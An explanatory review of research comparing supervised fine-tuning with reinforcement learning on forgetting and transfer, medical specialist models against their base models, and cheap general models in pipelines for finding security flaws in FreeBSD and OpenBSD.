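Fine-tuning moved the representations about twice as far as reinforcement learning did on reasoning tasks. On non-reasoning tasks the distances were almost equal, yet the scores differed by 32 points, so this measure doesn't explain the worst losses. The models' word choices show a clearer difference. When the models were asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens compared with the base model, while fine-tuning changed 158, including many uses of "Wait" and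 "Alternatively", which belong in a maths solution.

### Forgetting

Forgetting, often called catastrophic forgetting, is the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on something new. It happens because the new training changes parameters that older abilities depend on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

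Their explanation is that reinforcement learning moves a model's outputs less. They measured this drift on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives an output probability p and the trained model gives it probability q, the divergence is

the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all outputs.

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from the model's own attempts, so A comes up six times as often as B and gets about six times as much reinforcement. If the trained model is right 95% of the time and keeps that ratio, it uses A 81% of the time and B 14%, and the drift is 0.32, the smallest possible for this success rate. If a teacher's examples all use B, fine-tuning on them might produce a model that uses B 90% of the time and A 5%. This model is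 also right 95% of the time, but its drift is 1.81.

Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which training labels would keep the small network closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that forgetting depends on whether the model might have produced the training outputs anyway.

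*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on outputs from reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Drift and forgetting were less strongly correlated in that paper (0.52), and larger drift did not always mean more forgetting.

### Fine-tuning for longer and on more examples

Two 2026 studies repeated the maths experiment and reached a different conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they found large gains in maths, small gains in code and science, and losses in following instructions, as Huan and colleagues had. They then trained for eight passes.

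| | Before training | Lowest point | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

The lowest scores came early in the first pass, as the model began writing very long answers. Its average LiveCodeBench answer grew from 765 tokens to about 22,000, then shrank to 12,500 as the score recovered. Repetition itself seems to help. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond after eight passes over 2,500 examples, but 46.8% after one pass over 20,000.

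Ren, Wang and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates, and supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. This is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do at its best, because their reinforcement-trained model reached only 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% from the same base model. Ren, Wang and colleagues did not match total computation between the two methods, and they say the comparison does not establish a general advantage for fine-tuning.

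Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether the earlier comparisons gave fine-tuning enough data. Reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. It used eight attempts per problem, whereas fine-tuning usually gets one correct solution. They therefore matched the two methods in several ways:

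- With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, fine-tuning transferred clearly less well.
- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it came close.
- With as many attempts in total, about 138,000 including 98,000 with wrong answers, it did about equally well.
- With the same total, but 90% of the attempts from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, it did better.

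The best mixture still requires reinforcement learning to produce most of its examples. Answer format probably also distorts these scores. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance for a test that usually offers ten options per question.

The replications support the finding that brief fine-tuning on a single teacher's solutions transfers poorly, but not the general rule. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes a similar view of the wider evidence. However, longer fine-tuning can make a model less safe, which reasoning scores don't measure. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that their model gave harmful answers to 53.7% of a set of dangerous requests after training, up from 20.0% before. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%.

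### Logic puzzles and realistic questions

Smaller models can also transfer what they learn from supervised fine-tuning. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on puzzles that need no knowledge of the world. The model must work out which variables must be true to satisfy a formula (deduction), the next number in a sequence (induction), or which starting facts could explain a conclusion (abduction). Two larger models wrote the worked solutions. The tests were five sets of realistic questions, including detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The table gives the best reported average for each type of training.

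| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.7 | 70.1 |
| Induction | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| Abduction | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| All three | 56.1 | 69.0 |

Gains on the realistic questions were uneven, reaching 14.6 points at most. Training helped in 50 of 64 cases on a test of plausible explanations and in 41 of 64 on a test of logic in ordinary language. Deduction ranked first for both models, ahead of induction by about a point or less. The best versions also had extra layers or blocks, which made them somewhat larger than 8 billion parameters.

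It is unclear what the models learned. The best scores on realistic tasks came from training on solutions by Llama-3.3-70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles in a test, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions. The models may have learned a habit of working through stated rules rather than a reliable method. In one example, a trained model reasoned correctly from a premise it suspected was false, while the untrained model relied on its knowledge of geography instead.

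### Long examples and a smaller model

The style of the training examples matters too. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, using 22,571 Polish questions in maths, programming and science. They kept the questions and answers the same and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the reasoning in three other styles. They then fine-tuned two Polish models, PLLuM-8B and Bielik-11B. The scores are average percentages over six tests, most of them on general language tasks.

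| Reasoning style | Average tokens of reasoning | PLLuM-8B | Bielik-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 49.4 | 78.1 |
| Detailed (the original) | 2,600 | 51.3 | 79.2 |
| Summarised | 400 | 46.3 | 69.9 |
| Childlike and vague | 3,700 | 40.5 | 67.8 |
| Lengthy | 9,900 | 34.9 | 77.1 |

The lengthy examples caused severe forgetting in the 8B model, whose score on general instructions in Polish fell from 65.6% to 36.4%. The 11B model lost some general ability but improved on hard English reasoning problems, from 52.1% to 59.9%. The detailed examples worked best for the 8B model overall, but they still reduced its programming score from 13.8% to 2.0%, while doubling the 11B model's.

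Langner and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the training also differed. The 8B model's learning rate was almost six times higher, which could by itself cause more forgetting. Both models trained on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, but the long examples averaged more than that, so the models may often not have seen the end of the solution. The 8B model also started out much weaker.

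### Specialists that teach another model

In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B as specialists in chemistry, physics or translation, using questions and answers without reasoning. Each specialist then wrote reasoning and answers, and the researchers used the good responses to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, the student. In chemistry, the in-task test covered the 14 kinds of molecule problem used in training, the in-domain test covered general chemistry, and the out-of-domain test covered maths, code and other reasoning.

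| Chemistry | In-task | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Specialist, all layers trained | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Its student | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Specialist, selected layers trained | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Its student | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.4 | 68.1 | 51.2 |

Training every layer tripled the in-task score but lowered scores on other tasks. The resulting specialist had largely stopped reasoning before it answered. Only 9% of its attempts contained a complete reasoning section, compared with 93% for the specialist with only selected layers trained. Its student model lost even more of its ability on other tasks. In physics, training every layer raised the in-task score by half a point and cut the out-of-domain score from 42.2 to 16.3.

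The student of the gentler specialist outscored Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, on in-task tests in all three subjects, though by less than half a point in physics and translation. Qwen3-32B led by 5 to 8 points on in-domain tests, which covered each subject more broadly. Learning to solve molecule problems had barely improved the student's general chemistry.

### Choosing unfamiliar tools

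Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained small Qwen3 models at Meta to find the right tools for a request. The model splits the request into steps, a keyword search fetches up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. Training used 21,361 requests and 1,419 tools. It began with supervised fine-tuning on examples generated by Llama-4-Maverick, a 402-billion-parameter model, followed by reinforcement learning. A request counts as solved only if the chosen tools exactly match the reference set. The four columns on the right show results on other collections of tools, with no further training.

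| | Familiar tools | ToolBench G2 | Gorilla | CRAFT | TaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 36.2 | 23.9 | 26.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 41.5 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, best prompting method | 30.6 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 47.9 | 80.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning supplied 61% to 87% of the gain on each unfamiliar collection, which suggests that it does more than memorise. The small model kept its skill when Zhou and colleagues replaced the keyword search with a better one, and its score on familiar tools rose. It lost to Maverick on TaskBench, where requests need several tools from new domains. Zhou and colleagues think that splitting up such requests takes some knowledge of the domain. Maverick dates from April 2025, so beating it on other tests doesn't show how the small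 model compares with the best general models of 2026.

### When gains carried over

Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions involve a lot of trial, checking and backtracking but hardly any mathematical knowledge. The model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that these tasks share a skill with Countdown. Its score for following instructions, which requires little searching, fell by three points.

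**Varied training tasks.** Zhou and colleagues' models learned from more than a thousand tools, and Orchestrator-8B trained with random subsets of its tool set. Both coped with new tools. In *WeaveAgent* (2026), a model for analysing satellite images trained with only two tools. Three trained versions never chose a third tool on the 62 test questions that called for it, although it was listed with a description. These systems differ in many other ways, so the contrast is at most weak evidence that variety helps. The kind of variety also matters, since Cao and colleagues got their lowest scores on realistic tasks from mixing all three kinds of puzzle. *Toolcompass* (2026) offers a possible reason why variety can fail to help. Standard reinforcement learning led a model to group tools by application rather than by function, so experience with one application's search tool would do little to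 help it use another's.

Reinforcement learning limits a model's drift from its original version by default, but supervised fine-tuning can do so too when it includes a penalty for drift, as Tu and colleagues showed. Making the penalty ten times stronger raised the chemistry specialist's out-of-domain score from 30.0 to 36.1 and lowered its in-task score from 39.4 to 22.4. A developer who needs only the chemistry task may reasonably accept the lower out-of-domain score.

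**A strong base model.** Ren, Wang and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen3 on the same maths examples. The table shows each model's scores before training and after eight passes through them.

| | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 22.0 → 33.7 | 9.1 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 61.8 → 74.4 | 37.5 → 55.1 |

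The 8B model gained almost as much as the 14B in maths and slightly more on MMLU-Pro, but only 1.9 points in code, compared with 17.6 for the 14B. The smallest model copied the look of careful reasoning, in one case repeating the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's strength, though. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these models, but it started with a lower MATH-500 score and gained less than a point on that test from the Countdown examples.

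## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

Medicine has the clearest series of tests in which researchers score a specialist against its own base model, the general model that its developers trained further. The two share an architecture, a size and their original pre-training, so a difference between their scores comes from the later training. A comparison with a model from another family mixes that training with everything else. In the geology study, for example, Qwen3-8B was ahead of a 70B Llama model before it had any geology training. The two kinds of comparison are related as follows:

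specialist − rival = (specialist − its base) + (its base − rival).

A paired test measures the first bracket, the value of the training. Someone choosing a model needs the total, and in medicine the second bracket has often been larger.

Comparing a medical model with the model it was built from has a weakness too, because the later training can teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length as well as teaching it medicine, and the difference in their scores includes all of these effects.

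### Early medical models gained little

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they were built from on exam-style questions. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), covered ten models and added questions about clinical notes.

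The ten medical models were BioMistral-7B, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, two sizes each of MediTron, OpenBioLLM and Med42-v2, and the 70-billion-parameter Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1. They were built from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Most of the developers who disclosed their data relied heavily on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and trained the base model further to predict the next token in them.

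Small changes in a prompt, such as the punctuation after the word "Question", can change a model's score. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose each model's prompt separately. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of examples, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. To test for significance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and calculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these differences excluded zero.

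On clinical notes, again with three examples, ten pairs of models were compared on three tests. The medical models won 8 of the 30 comparisons (26.7%), tied 5 (16.7%) and lost 17 (56.7%). Two of the tests ask what an abbreviation in a note stands for, and the third asks whether a statement follows from a note, so they cover a narrow part of clinical work. Some of the losses were failures to answer in the required form. When the researchers forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, losses fell to 43.3% and wins rose to 33.3%.

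On exam-style questions without examples, the medical models won 9.0% of cases when each model had its own prompt. That figure rose to 74.2% when Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and counted any lead as a win. None of the original papers on these models had tested for statistical significance.

The extra training on medical text had a small effect. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the exam-style tests, the medical models outperformed their base models in 53.8% of cases and did worse in none, though the average margin was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, the fine-tuned models tied in 90.7% of cases. The gains are probably small because common collections of general training text already include PubMed articles, so the base models may have been trained on much of the same material.

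### Newer specialists do better than their bases

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and compared them by win rate. On each benchmark, a model gets 1 for every other model it beats and 0.5 for every tie. The average across benchmarks gives larger benchmarks more weight. The table shows win rates on the benchmarks with checkable answers.

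| Base model | Specialist | Base | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 |

A sixth specialist, a later version of MedGemma 4B, scored 0.376. The MedGemma and AntAngelMed gains appear on most of the benchmarks. But a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, so these figures don't measure how many more questions a specialist gets right.

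The two Baichuan rows suggest that some of the apparent gain from medical training comes from reasoning. Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers, but its base does not. Baichuan-M3 started from a model that already reasoned, and it has no advantage over that model on checkable questions, though it leads on open-ended tasks by 0.568 to 0.516.

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy of 13 open medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on eight existing benchmarks, which consist mostly of exam-style questions. They then built a new test, MR-Bench, from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task, the model is given a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and part of the prescription list, and chooses the missing medication from eight options. Some of the wrong options are drugs that interact badly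 with the right one. In the other task, the model chooses the procedures for the admission. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of the pairs of base and medical models, with the base model's score first.

| Specialist | Base model | Eight existing tests | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 → 51.6 | 37.1 → 26.9 |
| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 61.3 | 28.5 → 39.7 |
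| MedS³-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 58.5 | 28.5 → 43.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 57.8 | 28.5 → 37.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 → 58.4 | 40.4 → 41.0 |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 → 59.8 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
| none | Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 43.6 |

On the existing tests, 12 of the 13 specialists scored higher than their base models, by 4% to 19% of the base score. The exception was ClinicalGPT-R1, whose released parameters appear to be faulty. On the hospital records, all nine specialists built on Llama models improved by 23% to 52%, but MedGemma 4B lost more than a quarter of its base model's score.

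### Why the results differ

Most of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on additional medical text, while many of the newer models were trained on worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers. If the base model already contains much of the medical knowledge, training it to apply that knowledge should help more than training it on more text.

The results for Med42-v2-8B, which appears in both studies, give this explanation some support. Its developers trained it largely on medical questions and instructions. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, it won two of the three clinical-note comparisons and lost one. Ren, Fan and colleagues found that it beat its base by 5% on the existing tests and by 40% on MR-Bench. But Med42-v2-70B, from the same developers, won none of the clinical-note comparisons and lost two, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

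Further training on specialised text can still help when the base model was trained on little of it. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained 7B models further on German medical text. Their Qwen2.5 model then won about 3.5 times as many comparisons as before against Mistral-Small-24B, a general model more than three times its size. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

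Weaker base models have more to gain from medical training. The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe raised Llama 3.1's score on MR-Bench by 8.8 points and Qwen2.5's by only 0.6, though the Qwen version still scored higher. Larger models may also gain less. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports that MedGemma beat Gemma 3 in most medical specialties at 4B, but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology at 27B.

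Whether a medical model beats its base can also depend on the test. UltraMedical, a specialist built on Llama 3.1 8B, beat its base by 12% on the existing tests and by 44% on MR-Bench. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. MedGemma 4B did better than its base on exam-style questions but worse on hospital records. Ren, Fan and colleagues suggest that training data drawn from exams or generated by models may not prepare a specialist for real records.

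The newer studies used the same set-up for all models instead of choosing the best prompt for each, though Warner and colleagues accepted correct answers in several formats, which removes one source of error. On MR-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 15.3% on the medication task, I suspect partly because it had trouble with questions that allow several answers. If so, some of the large gains over Llama come from learning the format. Repeating the test with a separately chosen prompt for each model would show how much.

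### Beating the base and losing to a newer model

Qwen3-8B, with no medical training, had the highest average among the small models on both the existing tests and MR-Bench. On the existing tests, the best specialist was BioMed-R1-8B. Its 4.7-point deficit breaks down as

61.3 − 66.0 = (61.3 − 51.5) + (51.5 − 66.0) = 9.8 − 14.5.

Medical training added 9.8 points, but the specialist started from a 2024 model that was 14.5 points behind the 2025 one.

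Much of that deficit comes from a single test in Chinese, on which Qwen3-8B scored 66.8% and BioMed-R1-8B 40.4%. On the other seven tests, the gap is 1.7 points, and BioMed-R1-8B scores higher on four of them, including one on rare diseases. On MR-Bench, Qwen3-8B leads MedS³-8B by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that a better general model gave users about as much improvement as the best medical training had added to an older one.

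Warner and colleagues found the same pattern among larger models. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and MedGemma 27B both scored 0.502, although Qwen3-8B has less than a third of the parameters. Baichuan-M2, which beat its own base model, scored slightly lower than the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B on checkable questions (0.552 to 0.559) but higher on open-ended tasks (0.476 to 0.413).

A specialised medical model can perform worse than the successor to its base model. MedGemma 27B was built from Gemma 3. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the South Korean company NAVER, compares MedGemma with Gemma 4 31B, a general model of similar size. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult licensing and specialty exam questions, MedGemma scored 25.7% according to its developers, while Gemma 4 scored 53.9% without reasoning at length. On published clinical cases, NAVER itself measured 63.3% for MedGemma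 and 75.9% for Gemma 4.

### Training a specialist from a stronger base

Developers can repeat their medical training on the new base, as the NAVER team did with Gemma 4. The team trained separate specialist models for exam questions, diagnosis and consultations, then trained one model, KMed-31B, to reproduce what each had learned. From the consultation data, it learned to ask for missing information and question mistaken assumptions.

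The table gives scores with reasoning switched on. The two HealthBench tests grade written replies in health conversations against criteria set by physicians, and the other two are multiple-choice.

| | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA | JAMA clinical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 | 78.0 |
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 62.3 | 88.9 |
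| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 | 71.3 | 87.8 |

KMed-31B scores almost the same as its base model on multiple-choice tests but 17 to 28 points higher on conversation tests. The same recipe had a similar effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which gained 14.5 points on HealthBench Hard and about two on MedXpertQA. For recent base models, most of the remaining benefit of medical training seems to be in how the model handles a consultation.

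The conversation scores need some caution because longer replies tend to meet more criteria. In one of NAVER's training experiments, a model scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before a correction for length and 3.8 after. The team chose a different reward for KMed-31B, which in the same experiment gave 50.5 before the correction and 31.9 after. They acknowledge that the correction changes the ranking on HealthBench Hard, so KMed-31B's lead there over Claude Opus 5 is not secure. Scores also depend on the grader. When Ren, Fan and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4.1 grade the same replies from one small model, the scores were 24.7% and 42.0%.

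On the other three tests in the table, the best large generalist beats KMed-31B by 10 to 13 points, and stronger general models have appeared since. The gap is wider for smaller specialists. On MR-Bench, GPT-5 scored 64.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.3%, about 20 points above the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. General models also lead in *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), where a model has to answer as a specialist would in a meeting about a cancer patient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first with 3.43 out of 5, and the best medical model, Meditron3-70B, only matched the general Ministral 3 14B.

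MedQA, a licensing-exam test whose scores are reported for many medical models, can no longer separate the leading models. Gemma 4 and KMed-31B both score 94.4% on it, and the large generalists in the table score between 96.3% and 96.5%. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, September 2026) reported that Darwin, a model from the medical company OpenEvidence, had scored 100%. That score is hard to interpret because some MedQA questions refer to missing images and others have wrong answers in the key.

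A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company needs a model it can run itself. For consultations, KMed-31B looks like a strong option, since it scored 59.2 on HealthBench Professional against 52.9 for Qwen3.5-397B, the best open-weight generalist NAVER tested. For questions with a single correct answer, the untuned Gemma 4 would do about as well as KMed-31B.

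## Reports from companies and working systems

Companies that sell AI systems report on work where nobody knows the answers in advance, as the writers of benchmark questions usually do. One example is looking for undiscovered security flaws in an operating system. The companies can also say what the work cost, and outsiders can sometimes confirm the results, since the software's developers either accept or reject a reported flaw. But unlike the component swaps, these reports seldom compare systems that differ in only one component, and the companies usually have a commercial interest in the results.

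### Eight models and one famous flaw

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to only a few organisations, and said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, then tried cheaper models on some of the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes the test. AISLE gave eight models the function containing the best-known flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system, and asked them to look for security problems. Each model had one call and no tools.

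All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, has 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active, and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The group also included the much larger DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. None of the models was specialised for security, so the test measures what cheap general models can do inside a pipeline.

The models did less well on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained it fully. Qwen3-32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure. In a third test, GPT-OSS-20b correctly identified dangerous-looking code as harmless, but GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models did not. That test used a single short snippet, which was probably in the models' training data.

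Fort concludes that no model is best at every security task and that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". The system is the pipeline that chooses which code to examine, checks the findings and prepares repairs, along with the expertise built into it. The tables don't include Mythos, so they can't show how far ahead it would have been on the same tasks.

### Finding the right function

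Several commenters in the discussion thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that AISLE had isolated the relevant code first. A real search starts with the whole codebase, and choosing the right function may be most of the work. Fort concedes that the scores are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan, and that the prompts often contained hints.

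In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, measured how much isolating the function matters. It gave five models a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times each on the whole file and eight times each on the single function. The table shows how often a model's main finding on the FreeBSD flaw was at least partly right.

| | Whole file | Function alone |
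|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

(The last figure comes from the run-by-run results. Semgrep's summary counts all eight of those runs as failures.)

Isolating the code clearly made the task much easier, but it did so for the large commercial models as well, which had also done badly on the whole file. I read this as support for Fort's view that the pipeline matters, but not as evidence that a small model is as good as Mythos. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports more success with a workflow that splits code into chunks, but it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are large general models.

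Semgrep also says that AISLE's models succeeded because the prompts described how the flaws worked. For the FreeBSD flaw, Semgrep's own results suggest that a model didn't need a description once it had the right function.

### Flagging code that is already fixed

Two days after Mythos's announcement, AISLE followed a reader's suggestion and also tested the models on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, which they should have called safe. Commenters in the thread counted correct detections in all 18 runs on the flawed code and false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

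Both counts match AISLE's table, in which six models had three runs on each version of the code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the repaired code in all three runs, Codestral in two, Qwen3-32B in one and GPT-OSS-120b in none. A seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, had two runs on the flawed code and one on the repaired code. With Gemma included, the models flagged the flawed code in 20 of 20 runs and the repaired code in 13 of 19.

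Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. A model with these rates would flag all 10, and it would also flag

9,990 × 12/18 = 6,660

sound functions. Only about one alert in 667 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 1,100 hours.

This overstates the problem, because repaired code looks almost exactly like the flawed version and is harder to judge than most code, which doesn't resemble a known flaw. But even a far lower false-alarm rate on ordinary code could be a nuisance. At 1%, the model would raise 100 false alarms to find 10 flaws, and the rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alerts to be real. Three clean runs on one function can't show that GPT-OSS-120b is anywhere near that rate, since a model that wrongly flags such code half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising no false alarms in three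 runs.

### The scanner

Fort's answer to the false alarms was that the rest of the system has to catch them. AISLE soon published a simple pipeline meant to do this, without isolating the code first. As Fort, in *System Over Model*, explains, the scanner treats every file in the same way:

1. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on the file.
2. A second call uses the briefing to look for flaws.
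3. Further calls review each finding sceptically over several rounds, with the ability to search the rest of the code, and a final call decides whether to keep it.

AISLE ran six models in this scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, three times before the repair and three times after. Three of the six were also in the earlier test, so comparing their results from the two tests shows what the pipeline changed.

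| | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: false alarms | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six models in each test | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

The scanner removed most of the false alarms but also lost some of the detections. However, the last column counts only false alarms about this one flaw, so a run could report other nonexistent flaws in the same file and still get a perfect score.

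The scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel gives a better idea of the noise. It covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines in ten hours, using OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings survived the review rounds, and the team used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were wrong, or which models the coding assistants used, so a large general model may have done some of the final checking. The model calls for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the benchmarks cost less than $100 in total, excluding the reviewers' time.

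Fort also reports that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that some escaped every model. The detection rate was higher in a study of 95 flaws that AISLE had found. According to AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, the best cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 68% of them when told which file to examine. But an AI system had already found all 95, so the set leaves out flaws that such systems miss.

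### An outside rerun

The scanner is public, so others can check it. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches courses on this kind of work, reports a run on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw.

| | Candidates | Survived review | Known flaw among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 30 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 173 | 21 | no |

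The misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated Gemma's scan of the relevant file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b's review stage kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeats. As with the small maths benchmarks, a single run can be quite misleading about a model.

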